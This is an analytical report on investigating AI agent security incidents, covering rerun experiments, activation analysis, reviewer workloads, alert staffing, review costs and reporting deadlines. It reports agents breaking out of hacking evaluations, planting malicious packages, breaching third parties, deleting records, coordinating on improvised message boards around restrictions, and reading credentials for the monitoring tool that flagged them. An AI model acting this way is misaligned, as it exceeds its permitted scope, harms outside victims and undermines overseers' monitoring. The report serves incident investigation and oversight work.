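The registration record, which gave more evidence that the company was real, made little difference, but the banner, which indicated that the attack was unauthorised, made a large one. Most of the activity that remained after the banner was added was reading, such as browsing public pages. The rates are consistent with 48 reruns per condition. If that was the sample size, the banner's effect is beyond reasonable doubt, but the registration record could still have reduced the rate by as much as 21 percentage points without the experiment clearly showing it.

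Mythos 5 responded differently. When Anthropic added signs of a real system at the point where the model was about to commit to its plan, the share of reruns in which it said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still acted outside its test environment about 45% of the time, much as before. It abandoned its original route only when a line in the output explicitly stated that the host was on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated way to publish the package in 22% of reruns. These results undermine the July explanation. If the model had attacked only because it misread its surroundings, it should have become more cautious as it grew less sure of that reading.

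Anthropic also tested whether Mythos 5 was continuing mainly because it had already started. A reminder to stay within the task's scope stopped the model in 90% of reruns when the reminder was the last thing it read, but in only 40% when three turns of its own activity followed the reminder. In July, the company had suggested that a clearer prompt would probably have prevented the incidents. But the reminder's effect faded within three turns, which is a reason to doubt that an instruction at the start of a 1,881-action run would have been enough.

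An edit can change an agent's behaviour regardless of what the edit says, so these experiments need a control. When Anthropic began the internal model's reasoning with a statement that the target was real, the model backed off every time. When it inserted a neutral statement instead, the model backed off 14% of the time, up from 5.5% with no insertion. The statement that the target was real therefore accounts for the increase from 14% to 100%.

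### Looking inside the model

A developer can also examine activations, the numbers inside a model as it processes text. One of Anthropic's tools turns activations into short written descriptions. Another measures how closely activations resemble those that usually come before a particular word. Mythos 5 referred to a simulation at 234 actions, and 44 of these (19%) had a description suggesting the environment was real. Words of doubt such as "perhaps" registered at 11.6% of positions in those passages, compared with 8.2% in comparable text.

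Anthropic rightly calls this evidence weak. The description tool can make things up. In some cases, it also described a model as "building a justification for continuing" when the model was openly writing an argument for continuing, so the description may only have summarised the text.

Anthropic found a stable sign of rationalisation in 10 of the 210 answers in which an internal model said it would stop and then carried on. It found no reliable sign in the control answers, where the model did stop, but there may have been too few of these to show a difference. If Anthropic checked only the 15 stopping answers to the same question, it would have found no sign about 48% of the time even if the sign were equally common in both groups.

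### Rebuilding the situation

Resampling starts from a run that has already gone wrong, so it doesn't show how often a model goes wrong on its own. To measure that, Anthropic built simulated hacking exercises with no solution inside the permitted scope and ran each model from the beginning. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as planting a malicious package or breaking into a third party's system, in 82% of 150 runs. Opus 5 did so in 31% and Mythos 5.1 in 33%.

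If each figure comes from 150 runs, the gap between Mythos 5 and the two newer models is far too large to be chance. The rates are harder to interpret, because the AI system that ran the exercises was trying to provoke bad behaviour, and nobody knows how often such conditions occur in real use. In every harmful run, the model had also said that its surroundings were fake in some way. This time it was correct, so a reader can't tell how much of the harm came from bias and how much from a sound inference.

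None of this shows where the behaviour came from. Anthropic searched its training records and found no single root cause. However, a version of Mythos 5 trained with more exercises in respecting boundaries reasoned with less bias, averaging 2.8 on a ten-point scale, compared with 4.1 for the released model. Anthropic had left some early exercises of this kind out of Mythos 5's training and now considers that a mistake. Only the developer can run such an experiment, because it requires repeating part of the model's training.

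### How many reruns an experiment needs

Investigators can estimate the number of reruns before they start. They usually want 80% power at the 5% level. This means that they have an 80% chance of detecting a difference if it exists and a 5% chance of reporting one if it doesn't. If the action occurs at rate p₁ in one condition and p₂ in the other, the number of reruns needed in each is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)².

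Telling 80% from 30% requires an n of 7.85 × 0.37 ÷ 0.25, or about 12. Telling 30% from 20% requires about 290, because the numerator is the same but the denominator is 0.01. A difference one-fifth as large therefore takes 25 times as many reruns. The formula slightly underestimates n for small samples, and a standard correction raises the 12 to about 16.

The seven incident runs each lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours. The table shows how much agent time a two-condition experiment would take if every rerun were that long.

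| Rates to tell apart | Reruns per condition | Hours of agent time for both conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 80% and 30% | 12 | 240–820 |
| 80% and 50% | 36 | 720–2,400 |
| 30% and 20% | 290 | 5,800–19,700 |
| 33% and 31% | 8,500 | 170,000–578,000 |

Reruns can happen in parallel, so with enough computing power even the third experiment could finish in a day or two. The last row shows why Anthropic's 150 runs can't settle whether Opus 5 or Mythos 5.1 behaves better. At rates like these, 150 runs per model can detect only gaps of about 15 points or more.

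Investigators can greatly reduce the computing needed for reruns by restarting late and stopping soon afterwards. The internal model recognised the real company at action 1,238 of 1,329, so a rerun from there skips 93% of the run. Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan at action 67 of 1,881, so restarting there skips very little, and investigators instead saved computing by following each rerun for only five turns. At one action per turn, 290 reruns in each of two conditions would take 2,900 actions, about one and a half times as many as the original run. The saving in computing is smaller than the action counts suggest, because the model has to process the earlier text before it can continue. A second model also has to simulate the tool outputs, and a third usually grades the result.

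Short reruns can't show what would have happened later. Suppose the internal model has a 5.5% chance of backing off in every ten actions. If each chance is independent of the last, half of all runs would back off within about 120 actions. If the same runs continue each time, many might never back off. Anthropic says it doesn't know which is closer to the truth, and only reruns longer than ten actions could settle it.

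Late restarts also leave out how the agent got into that position, and the text it inherits may push it to continue. This matters most when investigators put one model into another's run. At the point where the internal model turned to neighbouring systems, Opus 5 almost never held back on the next turn, while Mythos 5 held back about 38% of the time. But when both started from the beginning in the simulated exercises, Mythos 5 behaved much worse than Opus 5. It makes sense to use short reruns to discard most possible causes, then use the expensive full-length runs to test the one or two that remain.

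Extra reruns from the same point also add less information than unrelated reruns would. They measure behaviour at that point precisely but reveal little about the rest of the run. If investigators took 29 reruns from each of ten points, and reruns from the same point were moderately alike (0.3 on the scale used earlier for related runs), the 290 reruns would provide as much information as about 31 unrelated ones. Trying many edits also raises the chance of a false positive. With 20 edits that have no effect, there is a 64% chance that at least one will appear to matter at the 5% level.

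Staff time also limits these experiments. Anthropic used AI graders to classify most of the outputs and could not check them all by hand. It has more confidence in differences between conditions than in any single rate, since a grader that is too strict or too lenient will often distort both conditions in a similar way. Its researchers also sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to believe something, and more reruns would not have resolved this. The assessment does not report how much computing or staff time the work took.

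### When investigators cannot run the model

Experiments on the original agent's behaviour all require a working copy of the model. OpenAI had encrypted the main model in the Hugging Face attack after the incident, and METR and Redwood did not have a working copy. The $400,000 in credits could pay for reading the transcripts many times over, but no amount of money would have let them rerun that model.

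METR therefore had to infer motives from what the agents wrote. An analysis agent read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour and tagged the reasons they gave, often several for each. It tagged 97 as wanting access to the scorer or information about it, 89 as wanting solutions or other agents' transcripts, and 21 as wanting to help their peers. The investigators did not have time to check the tags carefully. Even if every tag is right, the tags show only which reasons the agents stated, and *Thought Branches* warns against assuming that a stated reason had any effect.

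With access to the model, investigators could have tested what motivated the agents. One agent wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Investigators could have restarted that agent without its peers' messages, or with a task it could solve, and seen which change made it stop. A researcher at OpenAI told METR that training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain cases. This might explain why they followed one another's requests, but the agreed scope of the investigation excluded that question.

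Other models are a poor substitute for the main model. METR could query GPT-5.6 Sol, but it might not behave the same way. Anthropic built a simplified version of the attack and ran eight of its production models through it, and none of them attacked the simulated Hugging Face. A version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to exploit flaws in scoring attacked it in 38% of runs. This makes such training a plausible cause of the real attack, but the evidence is about Claude, not OpenAI's model.

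OpenAI had good reason to encrypt a model that had just taken part in a break-in. Encryption doesn't destroy a model, so the company could presumably restore it in an isolated environment for a later inquiry. Anthropic said in July that the review it was discussing with METR would include the ability to sample from the models involved. Investigators should establish whether they can sample from the model before they plan any experiments, because that determines whether an experimental budget is worth having.

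### Publishing before the explanation is ready

Anthropic attributes its July mistake partly to its wish to disclose the incidents quickly. That wish was reasonable. The company notified its partner and began contacting the victims four days after the review started, and was soon working with two of them to repair the damage. Publishing on 30 July also gave other developers a reason to search their own records six weeks earlier than if Anthropic had waited for its experiments.

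If the first explanation of an incident is wrong, developers may fix the wrong thing. Sealing the test environments would be enough if the incidents were purely operational, but if the models were reckless, their training and monitoring need work too. The practical damage seems to have been limited in this case, because Anthropic had already begun to address both. In July it said that Mythos 5 had gone to lengths that fell short of ideal behaviour and promised more training to correct this, and on 31 August, before the assessment came out, it announced stronger monitoring.

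First explanations are hard to replace, however. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* still said that the cause "was not a model deciding to break out" and quoted the passage about the misconfiguration. That account correctly explains how Claude reached the internet, but not why the models kept attacking once they were there.

Anthropic could have reported the same actions on the same day without saying what Claude believed, by writing that Claude "repeatedly described its surroundings as simulated", which the transcripts supported. There is a strong case for quickly disclosing what happened, whom it affected and what the developer has shut down, but a much weaker one for quickly disclosing motives, which a quick review can't test. If the first announcement gave a date for the fuller analysis, readers would know to expect a revision, and the developer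 would find it harder to spend the money for experiments on more searching.

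## Dividing the investigators' time

In the 2026 reviews, people kept several jobs for themselves. They set the questions, requested data, interviewed staff, judged how serious each case was, checked what the AI systems had written, and decided what to publish. Few of these jobs take less time when there are fewer transcripts, so investigators should set aside time for them before working out how much they can read.

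### What people did themselves

The investigators agreed on seven questions with OpenAI. Six closely resembled questions that METR had already published for investigations of this kind. OpenAI requested the seventh, which was whether ExploitGym itself had contributed to the agents' behaviour.

The team did most of its interviews with OpenAI researchers on the first visit. Several researchers said that the models had tended to set up improvised message boards since at least May. The team could not have learned this from its July transcripts.

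Judging severity is harder to delegate because it depends on what the judge cares about. In July, Anthropic said the incident involving Opus 4.7 had the most serious impact, because the model had got into a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data. In September, Anthropic added that the model had also downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Yet Anthropic was by then most concerned about Mythos 5, and gave Opus 4.7 much milder ratings, which it called subjective. The two rankings are compatible because the first measured damage and the second measured how the model reasoned and behaved. Reviewers would do well to score damage and behavior separately. In METR's sweeps, GPT-5.6 Sol used a single scale for how "important or interesting" an entry was, so a curious but harmless episode could outrank a damaging one.

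Publication took substantial work. Between 1 and 24 August, METR's team sent OpenAI six versions of its report, and OpenAI returned four rounds of comments. Because OpenAI limited the number of verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, the team paraphrased others and marked the phrases it wasn't sure it had understood. It left out one passage because a paraphrase would have implied more certainty than the team had. Anthropic's staff had to contact three victims, Anthropic's evaluation partner and the operators of the public software registry that Mythos 5 had used. They also had to redact a transcript for release.

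### Fifty hours before any checking

One person would need 50 hours to read a thousand pages of the analysis agents' reports at three minutes a page, which leaves time to mark doubtful claims. Reading at two minutes a page, as assumed earlier, would take 17 hours less, but only if the reader never stopped to mark anything. Three people working six eight-hour days have 144 hours between them, so the reports would take up more than a third of their time, not counting any time spent reading transcripts.

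Checking the claims takes even longer. Suppose each page makes one important claim, and a person needs ten minutes to find its source and read the surrounding text. Checking all thousand claims would take another 167 hours, for a total of 217.

The team could instead check 150 claims drawn at random, which would take 25 hours. If 15 were wrong, the error rate across all the claims would probably be between 6% and 16%. If all 150 were correct, the rule of three would give an upper bound of about 2% on the error rate. This kind of check can't detect what the reports leave out.

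Investigators can sometimes test a claim more quickly than by reading the source. METR had an unconfirmed account that a risky experiment had crashed the agents that volunteered for it. It didn't have time to check their transcripts, so it counted how many agents had stopped running. Seven had stopped in the five minutes before another agent called off the experiment, and no other five-minute interval in the surrounding 16 hours had more than four. This doesn't prove the account, but the count could easily have contradicted it.

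### A way to divide the hours

The table shows one way to divide the 144 hours. The times per item are assumptions, which a team should replace with its own after the first day.

| Use | Work | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, data requests, interviews and drafting | | 48 |
| Reading the machine's reports | 100 pages at 3 minutes | 5 |
| Flagged cases | 200 first looks at 5 minutes, 40 full checks at 45 minutes | 47 |
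| Random checks | 150 claims at 10 minutes | 25 |
| Reading outside the machine's suggestions | 19 passages of 20,000 tokens at an hour | 19 |
| Total | | 144 |

The plan allows for only 100 pages of reports, so the investigators would have to ask for short ones. They should still draw the 150 claims from the full output, because an analysis agent that summarises badly may drop the claims that most need checking.

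Flagged cases get the largest share of the reading time. A first look removes the obvious false alarms, and in the table one flag in five is assumed to need a full check after that. The team should start with the most serious flags, since it may not reach the end of the list. With 400 flags instead of 200, the first looks alone would take 33 hours, leaving time for about 18 of the 80 full checks needed.

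The 19 hours of outside reading cover about 380,000 of the 6.5 billion tokens, far too few to find a rare break-in. But the reading can reveal something common that nobody thought to write a scanner for, since a behaviour that appears in a tenth of all passages has an 86% chance of turning up in at least one of the 19. When staff at the UK AI Security Institute read transcripts by hand, they noticed that some models seldom used their reasoning mode, although the testers had set it to "high". A count then confirmed that one developer's models had hardly used it.

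Investigators should do some of this reading before they see any machine-written reports. METR thinks its analysis agents' biases probably influenced its own impressions, and it is hard to read a transcript without preconceptions after reading a summary of it.

The right division depends on the aim. A team estimating prevalence should move hours from flagged cases to random checks, which should cover records the machine passed over as well as its claims. If the first 30 random checks turn up ten errors, the team should stop working through the flags and fix the sweep that produced them.

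### How well people read

All of these figures depend on the assumption that a person who opens a bad run will recognise it. Research on visual search suggests that this becomes less likely when bad runs are rare. Wolfe and colleagues (2005) had people search images for a target and varied how often it was present. People missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect.

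The effect may differ in size for transcripts. Looking for an object in a picture takes seconds, while someone reviewing a run can spend an hour on it, follow the argument and reread earlier parts. But the direction is probably the same, because a person who has just read fifty harmless transcripts expects the next one to be harmless too and may skim it.

If so, reviewers who test themselves on a set with many bad runs will overestimate how many they catch in ordinary work. The effect would do most damage in a sample of unflagged records, where bad runs are rarest and people are supposed to catch what the filter missed. If readers recognise a share r of the bad runs they open, a clean sample of n runs supports an upper bound of about

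3 ÷ (n × r).

If investigators read 300 runs and find no bad ones, the upper bound on the rate of bad runs is 1% if they catch every bad run they read, but 1.4% if they miss 30% of them. They can estimate their miss rate by mixing planted cases into the runs they read, as they would to test a filter. The planted cases also make bad runs less rare, which may help investigators miss fewer of them.

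Even good timings of people reading agent records are hard to apply to other reviews. The experts who labelled the TRAIL records took 30 to 40 minutes per record. At 250 words a minute, a person can read about 12,000 tokens in 35 minutes, but a run of five million tokens is more than 400 times as long. The experts were also marking every error, which takes longer than checking one flag. The study treated their labels as the correct answers, so it measured the models' accuracy but not the experts'.

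Readers may also disagree, as the experts in the DigitalOcean study did about which runs were informative. Verdicts can be uncertain even when there is little to read. METR's sweep for agents warning humans returned ten hits, and METR gives only a range for how many were real cases.

When bad runs are rare, the simple percentage of agreement makes reviewers look better than they are. Suppose two people read the same 1,000 runs. Each calls 20 of them bad, but they have only ten of those in common. They agree on 980 runs, or 98%. Two people who each picked 20 runs at random would agree on about 96%, almost entirely because both would call most runs harmless. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for this:

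kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

The chance-corrected agreement is (0.98 − 0.961) ÷ (1 − 0.961), or about 0.49, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Of the 30 runs that at least one reviewer called bad, the reviewers agreed on a third.

A shared set of written definitions should help. The UK AI Security Institute said its case study would have benefited from a tighter protocol for manual review, with reviewers recording whether each feature was present and how often, and a sampling procedure that put statistical bounds on the results. Having a second person read everything would double the hours. Instead, the second person could independently read all the most serious cases and about ten of the rest, chosen at random. The two reviewers would discuss these cases only after both had written down a verdict.

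### What reading tools save

Docent and Inspect Scout, the two transcript-reading tools introduced earlier, aim to reduce the amount of text people have to read. Docent picks out faults and odd behaviour and shows them to the user. According to Transluce, which makes it, Docent revealed that some software packages were missing from a hacking benchmark called InterCode. Adding them raised the share of tasks that GPT-4o solved from 68.6% to 78%. The fault was clearly worth fixing, but those percentages don't measure how much reading time Docent saved. Transluce's announcement supports its claim that the tool "accelerates analysis" with examples instead of timings.

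Meridian Labs describes Scout as a way to run many scans in parallel (25 transcripts at a time by default) and view the results next to the transcripts. Users can restrict a scan to certain runs, resume one that stopped halfway, and label transcripts in the viewer to compare their own verdicts with the scanner's. Its introductory documentation doesn't give a figure for hours saved either. Both tools very likely save time on finding a passage, because nobody has to scroll through hundreds of messages. It is less clear whether they save time on understanding it. METR's analysis agents built similar tools for its investigators, who still found passages difficult to interpret without much surrounding context.

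A team could measure how much time the tool saves during a review. It would randomly assign 40 flagged runs, half to readers with the tool and half to readers without it, and record the time and the verdicts. It should include some planted cases, because the tool might cut reading time by leading readers to miss evidence.

### The warnings before the attack

Even an accurate reading is of little use if the reader can't act on it. OpenAI had several warnings in the weeks before its agents attacked Hugging Face.

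Around 26 May, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged an agent probing the internal network. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym evaluation whose agents were using the company's software store as a message board and a route to other machines. The on-call staff advised that the evaluation didn't need to be stopped. Agents had gained administrator access to the store the day before and went on using it for another week.

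Staff responded much more strongly to the third warning. Heavy traffic from the agents knocked the store offline late on 4 July, and the next day staff discovered that someone had taken control of it. They shut it down that day, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the flaws the agents had used. Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July. Just after midnight on 8 July, agents reached the internet again, and by that evening they had a new message board. The break-in at Hugging Face began on 11 July, two weeks after the on-call staff decided to let the evaluation run.

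The staff who investigated on 27 June had found the message board. But OpenAI says that in early July, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents were unaware of the board and of the significance of the agents' messages. The response on 5 July therefore dealt with a broken server, but not with agents that had learned to work together around their restrictions. Patching the server gave those agents a reason to look for another way through.

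The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* calls the timeline the interesting part of the report. OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The on-call decision was probably more reasonable than it looks in hindsight, since network probing is expected during a hacking test and most such alerts must be harmless. But a few days' pause would have been a small loss compared with what followed. Delay can also put the monitoring itself at risk. The Next Web reports that the agents later read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets, including credentials for the tool that had raised the alert.

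Anthropic acted faster in July, when it stopped its cybersecurity evaluations a day before it identified the three incidents. OpenAI's disclosure had already alerted it to the danger, but the people reviewing the transcripts could evidently get the evaluations stopped because of a suspicion.

### People to answer the alarms

OpenAI now plans to monitor its models' reasoning and actions wherever they have access to tools, including in training and evaluations. It aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. The most serious alerts will page someone at any hour, and that person may end the experiment. If the teams can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also working on a way to stop evaluations automatically when nobody answers.

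This is much better than the situation in June, because responders no longer have to prove that something is wrong before they stop it. OpenAI says the monitoring it now runs would have paged its security team more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face. That is plausible, but the test covers one known attack, which OpenAI had studied while expanding the monitoring.

The plan for monitoring sets deadlines but doesn't specify the number of responders. Keeping one person on duty at all times takes 168 hours a week, or just over four people working 40 hours each, and closer to five with holidays and illness. OpenAI's plan mentions safety, security and research teams. Keeping one person from each on duty at all times would take about 15 people, even if there were no alerts.

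False alarms could raise that number quickly. If a company monitors a million runs a day and one in 10,000 sets off a false page, its investigators will get 100 false pages a day. At 30 minutes each, those pages would take 50 hours. Two people on duty around the clock provide only 48 hours, so each team would need at least three on duty at all times. Halving the false-alarm rate would probably save more staff time than any reading tool.

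Thirty minutes is also very little time to understand a long run. A person reading without a break would get through about 10,000 tokens, or 0.2% of a run of five million. Responders will mostly have to rely on the monitor's account and the passages it selects, and many alerts will remain unclear when the time is up. If one page in ten remained unclear, the company would be pausing work ten times a day. Researchers would complain, and responders would be under pressure to call doubtful alerts false.

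The company could find out whether this is happening by planting a realistic test alert every week or so, without warning the people on duty. It could then measure how long they took to answer and how often they stopped the run.

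## Drawing up a budget and comparing sampling plans

A company pays for a duty rota whether or not anything goes wrong. A review of finished runs is a single job, and investigators can estimate most of what it needs before they start:

computing cost = tokens × passes × price per token + cost of reruns

investigator hours = flags × time per flag + checks + writing

Tokens are the total length of the records a model will read, and passes are the number of times it will read them. Checks include random tests of the model's claims. Writing covers all work that doesn't depend on the number of records, including interviews and data requests.

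A budget is more useful when it totals reviewer hours separately from computing costs. At a wage of $100 an hour, checking 1,000 flags for ten minutes each would cost about $16,700, which looks small beside a large computing bill. But it would also occupy three people for seven working days, and a team with a deadline may not have that long.

### What one pass costs

A company with 100,000 finished runs that average a million tokens each has 100 billion tokens it could review. Providers charge less for input, the text a model reads, than for output, the text it writes. Most of a reviewer's bill is for input, so the table uses the input prices in Anthropic's *Pricing* at the start of December 2026 and those that OpenAI listed in late September. Both companies charge half price for batch jobs, in which the customer submits a large set of requests and waits for the results.

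| Model | Input price per million tokens | One pass over 100 billion tokens | The same pass as a batch job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 or GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $10,000 | $5,000 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 or GPT-6 Sol | $2 | $200,000 | $100,000 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 | $400,000 | $200,000 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | $800,000 | $400,000 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 | $1,000,000 | $500,000 |

The prices for Haiku and the OpenAI models apply only to shorter prompts. Haiku costs five times as much per token when a prompt exceeds 100,000 tokens, and Astra's input price doubles when a prompt exceeds 272,000, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. Astra also couldn't read a million-token run in one prompt, because OpenAI limits its input to 922,000 tokens. Investigators would therefore split each transcript into pieces. Small pieces are the cheapest to read, but they make it harder for a model to notice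 anything that develops over a whole run.

The bill can easily exceed the table's figures. If a model writes 20,000 tokens of reasoning and findings for every million it reads, output adds 10% to the bill at Sonnet's price of $10 per million output tokens. Anthropic says its newer models divide the same text into about 30% more tokens than its older ones. A company that counted its tokens with an older model would therefore need about $260,000 for the Sonnet pass, so investigators should count tokens with the model they intend to use.

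Reviewing hacking transcripts may require a special model, as METR found at OpenAI. GPT-5.6 Cyber, which OpenAI lists separately from its main models, costs $12.50 per million tokens, or $1.25 million for this set. OpenAI listed GPT-5.6 Sol, the model METR used, at $4 per million tokens. At that price, METR's $400,000 would buy one pass over 100 billion tokens if all of it were spent on input tokens.

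Caching makes repeated passes much cheaper. The provider stores the processed text for a short time, and the customer pays a small fraction of the normal price each time a new question reuses it. On Sonnet 5.5, storing a million tokens for five minutes costs $2.50 and each reuse costs 10 cents, so twelve separate sweeps would cost $3.60 per million tokens instead of $24. The questions have to follow one another within minutes, or within an hour if the customer pays $4 for longer storage. Caching therefore suits investigators who know all their questions in advance, but it doesn't help when they rewrite a definition the next day after reading the first results, so a sensible budget allows for at least two passes at full price.

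Reruns benefit from caching too, because every rerun from the same point starts with the same history. An experiment with 290 five-action reruns in each of two conditions takes 2,900 actions. If the model reads 500,000 tokens of history before each action, the reading would cost $5,800 at Opus 5.5's prices without caching and about $300 with it. The model's output, the simulated tools and the grading are extra.

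### How long a pass takes

Providers also limit how many tokens a customer can send each minute, so

shortest time = tokens × passes ÷ tokens allowed per minute.

The first two rows of the table use the highest standard limits in Anthropic's *Rate limits*, and the others use the limits OpenAI gave METR.

| Limit, in tokens a minute | Who gets it | One pass over 100 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 4 million | Anthropic's top standard tier, for Fable 5.2 | 17 days |
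| 10 million | Anthropic's top standard tier, for Opus, Sonnet or Haiku 5.5 | 7 days |
| 40 million | METR on its first visit | 42 hours |
| 400 million | METR on its third visit | 4 hours |

METR's first limit of 40 million was the same as the one *gpt-5 and gpt-5-mini rate limit updates* (Willison, 2025) gives for OpenAI's top GPT-5 tier, which customers reached after spending $1,000. Only the increases on the later visits were special treatment.

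A cheaper model saves money but not time, because Haiku has the same rate limit as Sonnet, so a $10,000 pass and a $200,000 pass both take a week. Cached tokens don't count towards Anthropic's rate limit, so twelve cached sweeps may take little longer than one. Batch jobs have separate limits. The top standard tier allows 500,000 requests in the queue, and splitting 100,000 transcripts into ten pieces each would produce a million requests, twice that limit.

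Large jobs can't start at full speed either. OpenAI's *Rate limits* advises customers who have reached a million tokens a minute to increase their traffic by no more than 50% every 15 minutes. At that pace, going from one million to 40 million tokens a minute takes two and a half hours. This hardly matters in a pass lasting a week, but it would lengthen a pass of 2 hours 43 minutes, the estimate for METR's records at its first limit, to about four and a half hours.

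Both companies also cap monthly spending on their top standard tiers at $200,000. Input charges alone for a full pass with Sonnet would reach the cap, and Anthropic would then suspend access until the next month unless it agreed to a higher limit. Investigators should ask for the increase before they begin.

The law may set a deadline as well. California gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to KPMG. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, allows 72 hours. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes that this duty rests on "reasonable belief", so the 72 hours may start before investigators have confirmed an incident. In the EU, the limit is two days when a general-purpose model causes serious and irreversible disruption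 to critical infrastructure, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

At 10 million tokens a minute, 72 hours is enough to read 43% of the company's records, and 15 days is enough to read them all twice. The rules in New York and the EU allow companies to report before they finish investigating. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) says that a developer in New York can amend its report if it learns more. Under the EU template for general-purpose models, providers record what they don't yet know, and Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* says they must update their reports regularly. The AI Act's separate rules for high-risk systems also allow an incomplete first report, according to Latham & Watkins.

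Many reviews will face no legal deadline. In New York, for example, a model's deception of its developer counts as an incident only if it happens outside a test designed to elicit it and materially increases catastrophic risk. Routine reviews may still become more common. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes the first state law to require independent safety audits, also from January 2027, and auditors will need a budget even in a year without incidents.

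### What a pilot can predict

Most of the numbers in these equations are guesses until investigators pilot the method on a small random sample of real records, often a few dozen runs. They count the tokens, run the AI reader, time themselves checking its flags, and scale up the results.

Fifty runs are too few to estimate a low flag rate. If the reader flags 1% of runs, there is a 61% chance that it will flag none of the 50, and the investigators will have no flags to time. A pilot of 1,000 runs would cost $2,000 at Sonnet's price and produce about ten flags. If it produced exactly ten, the true rate would probably lie between 0.5% and 1.8%. At ten minutes a flag, checking the flags from all 100,000 runs would then take between 80 and 305 hours. Even the low end of that range is more than one person can do in a week.

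The time per flag is also uncertain, because most flags take a moment to review and a few take hours. If the standard deviation of the times is about equal to their average, timing 30 flags gives the average to within roughly a third. Investigators who get only ten flags from the pilot should keep timing themselves during the main review and revise the estimate.

A few very long runs can make the estimate of average length even less accurate. Suppose 98% of the company's runs are 500,000 tokens long and the other 2% are 25.5 million, which still gives an average of one million. A pilot of 50 runs has a 36% chance of including no long ones, in which case the investigators would budget $100,000 for a pass that costs $200,000. The pilot has a 37% chance of including exactly one, which gives the correct budget, and a 26% chance of including two or more, which gives a budget of at least $300,000.

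Investigators can avoid this problem because a computer can measure the size of every file, so they don't need to sample length. A company can send a list of file sizes before it hands over any transcripts. The longest runs can then form a group with its own small pilot, which they need because long runs also produce more flags. If the reader has a 1% chance of raising a false alarm in each million tokens, it has a 23% chance of raising at least one in a run of 25.5 million, and a person will probably need longer to check an alarm in a run that long. A pilot without long runs therefore underestimates length, flags and checking time.

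A pilot of this size cannot predict how many bad runs a rare-incident search will find. If five of the 100,000 runs are bad, a sample of 50 has a 0.25% chance of containing any of them. To estimate recall, investigators have to plant altered transcripts in the pilot.

### Three plans for the same records

Suppose the company's records do contain five bad runs. The AI reader costs $2 per million tokens, recognises 80% of the bad runs it reads and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. A person needs ten minutes to dismiss a false alarm. The investigators are considering three plans:

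- Plan A: the reader reads 1,000 runs drawn at random.
- Plan B: a cheap filter selects 2% of the runs, including 90% of the bad ones, and the reader reads those.
- Plan C: the reader reads everything.

The last two rows of the table assume that a plan misses each bad run independently of the others.

| | A: random sample | B: filter, then read | C: read everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs the reader reads | 1,000 | 2,000 | 100,000 |
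| Cost of that reading | $2,000 | $4,000, plus the filter | $200,000 |
| False alarms, and time to dismiss them | 10, in 1.7 hours | 20, in 3.3 hours | 1,000, in 167 hours |
| Chance of finding a particular bad run | 0.8% | 72% | 80% |
| Chance of finding at least one | 4% | 99.8% | 99.97% |
| Chance of finding all five | almost none | 19% | 33% |

The filter costs almost nothing if it is a text search, and about $10,000 if Haiku reads every run in short pieces. With Haiku as the filter, Plan B costs $14,000 in total. Plan C costs $186,000 more and finds 0.4 more bad runs on average, or $465,000 per extra bad run. A small-model filter also takes a week at 10 million tokens a minute, so Plan B would be much faster than Plan C only with a text search.

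The filtered runs would probably produce more than 20 false alarms. A false-alarm rate of 10% would produce about 200, and people would need 33 hours to dismiss them, which is still only a fifth of the time that Plan C requires.

Investigators could use a small part of the savings to have a second model read the 2,000 filtered runs. If it also caught 80% of the bad ones and its misses were unrelated to the first reader's, the two together would catch 96%. Overall recall would rise to 86%, and the chance of finding all five to 48%. Both figures are higher than Plan C's, and the reading would cost $8,000.

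### When the ranking changes

These results depend heavily on the assumption that misses are independent. In practice, bad runs often resemble one another, as four of Anthropic's seven did, and a model that misses one may well miss them all. The table shows how the chance of finding at least one bad run changes when the assumptions fail.

| Situation | A: random sample | B: filter, then read | C: read everything |
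|---|---|---|---|
| Misses are independent | 4% | 99.8% | 99.97% |
| The reader recognises all five bad runs (80% chance) or none | 4% | 80% | 80% |
| The filter catches only 10% of bad runs | 4% | 34% | 99.97% |
| The filter catches none | 4% | 0% | 99.97% |
| The reader recognises none | 0% | 0% | 0% |

If the reader detects either all the bad runs or none of them, the average number found stays the same, but finding at least one is no longer nearly certain. The company now has a one in five chance of spending $200,000 and wrongly concluding that nothing happened. Having the same model read the records again would not help, but using a different model might, even one with lower recall.

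The filter and the reader may also miss the same bad runs. If the reader would have missed every bad run that the filter drops, Plan B finds exactly what Plan C finds, and the extra reading in Plan C is wasted. If the reader would have recognised all of them, Plan B's recall is 70%, ten points below Plan C's. The value of reading everything therefore depends on how well the reader recognises the bad runs that the filter drops. Investigators can test this by planting cases that the filter is likely to miss and giving them directly to the reader.

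A badly chosen filter is the more serious danger for Plan B, as Anthropic's July review showed. If the filter caught none of the five bad runs, a random sample would cost half as much as Plan B and have a better chance of finding one, though still only 4%. Plan C would be the only good option.

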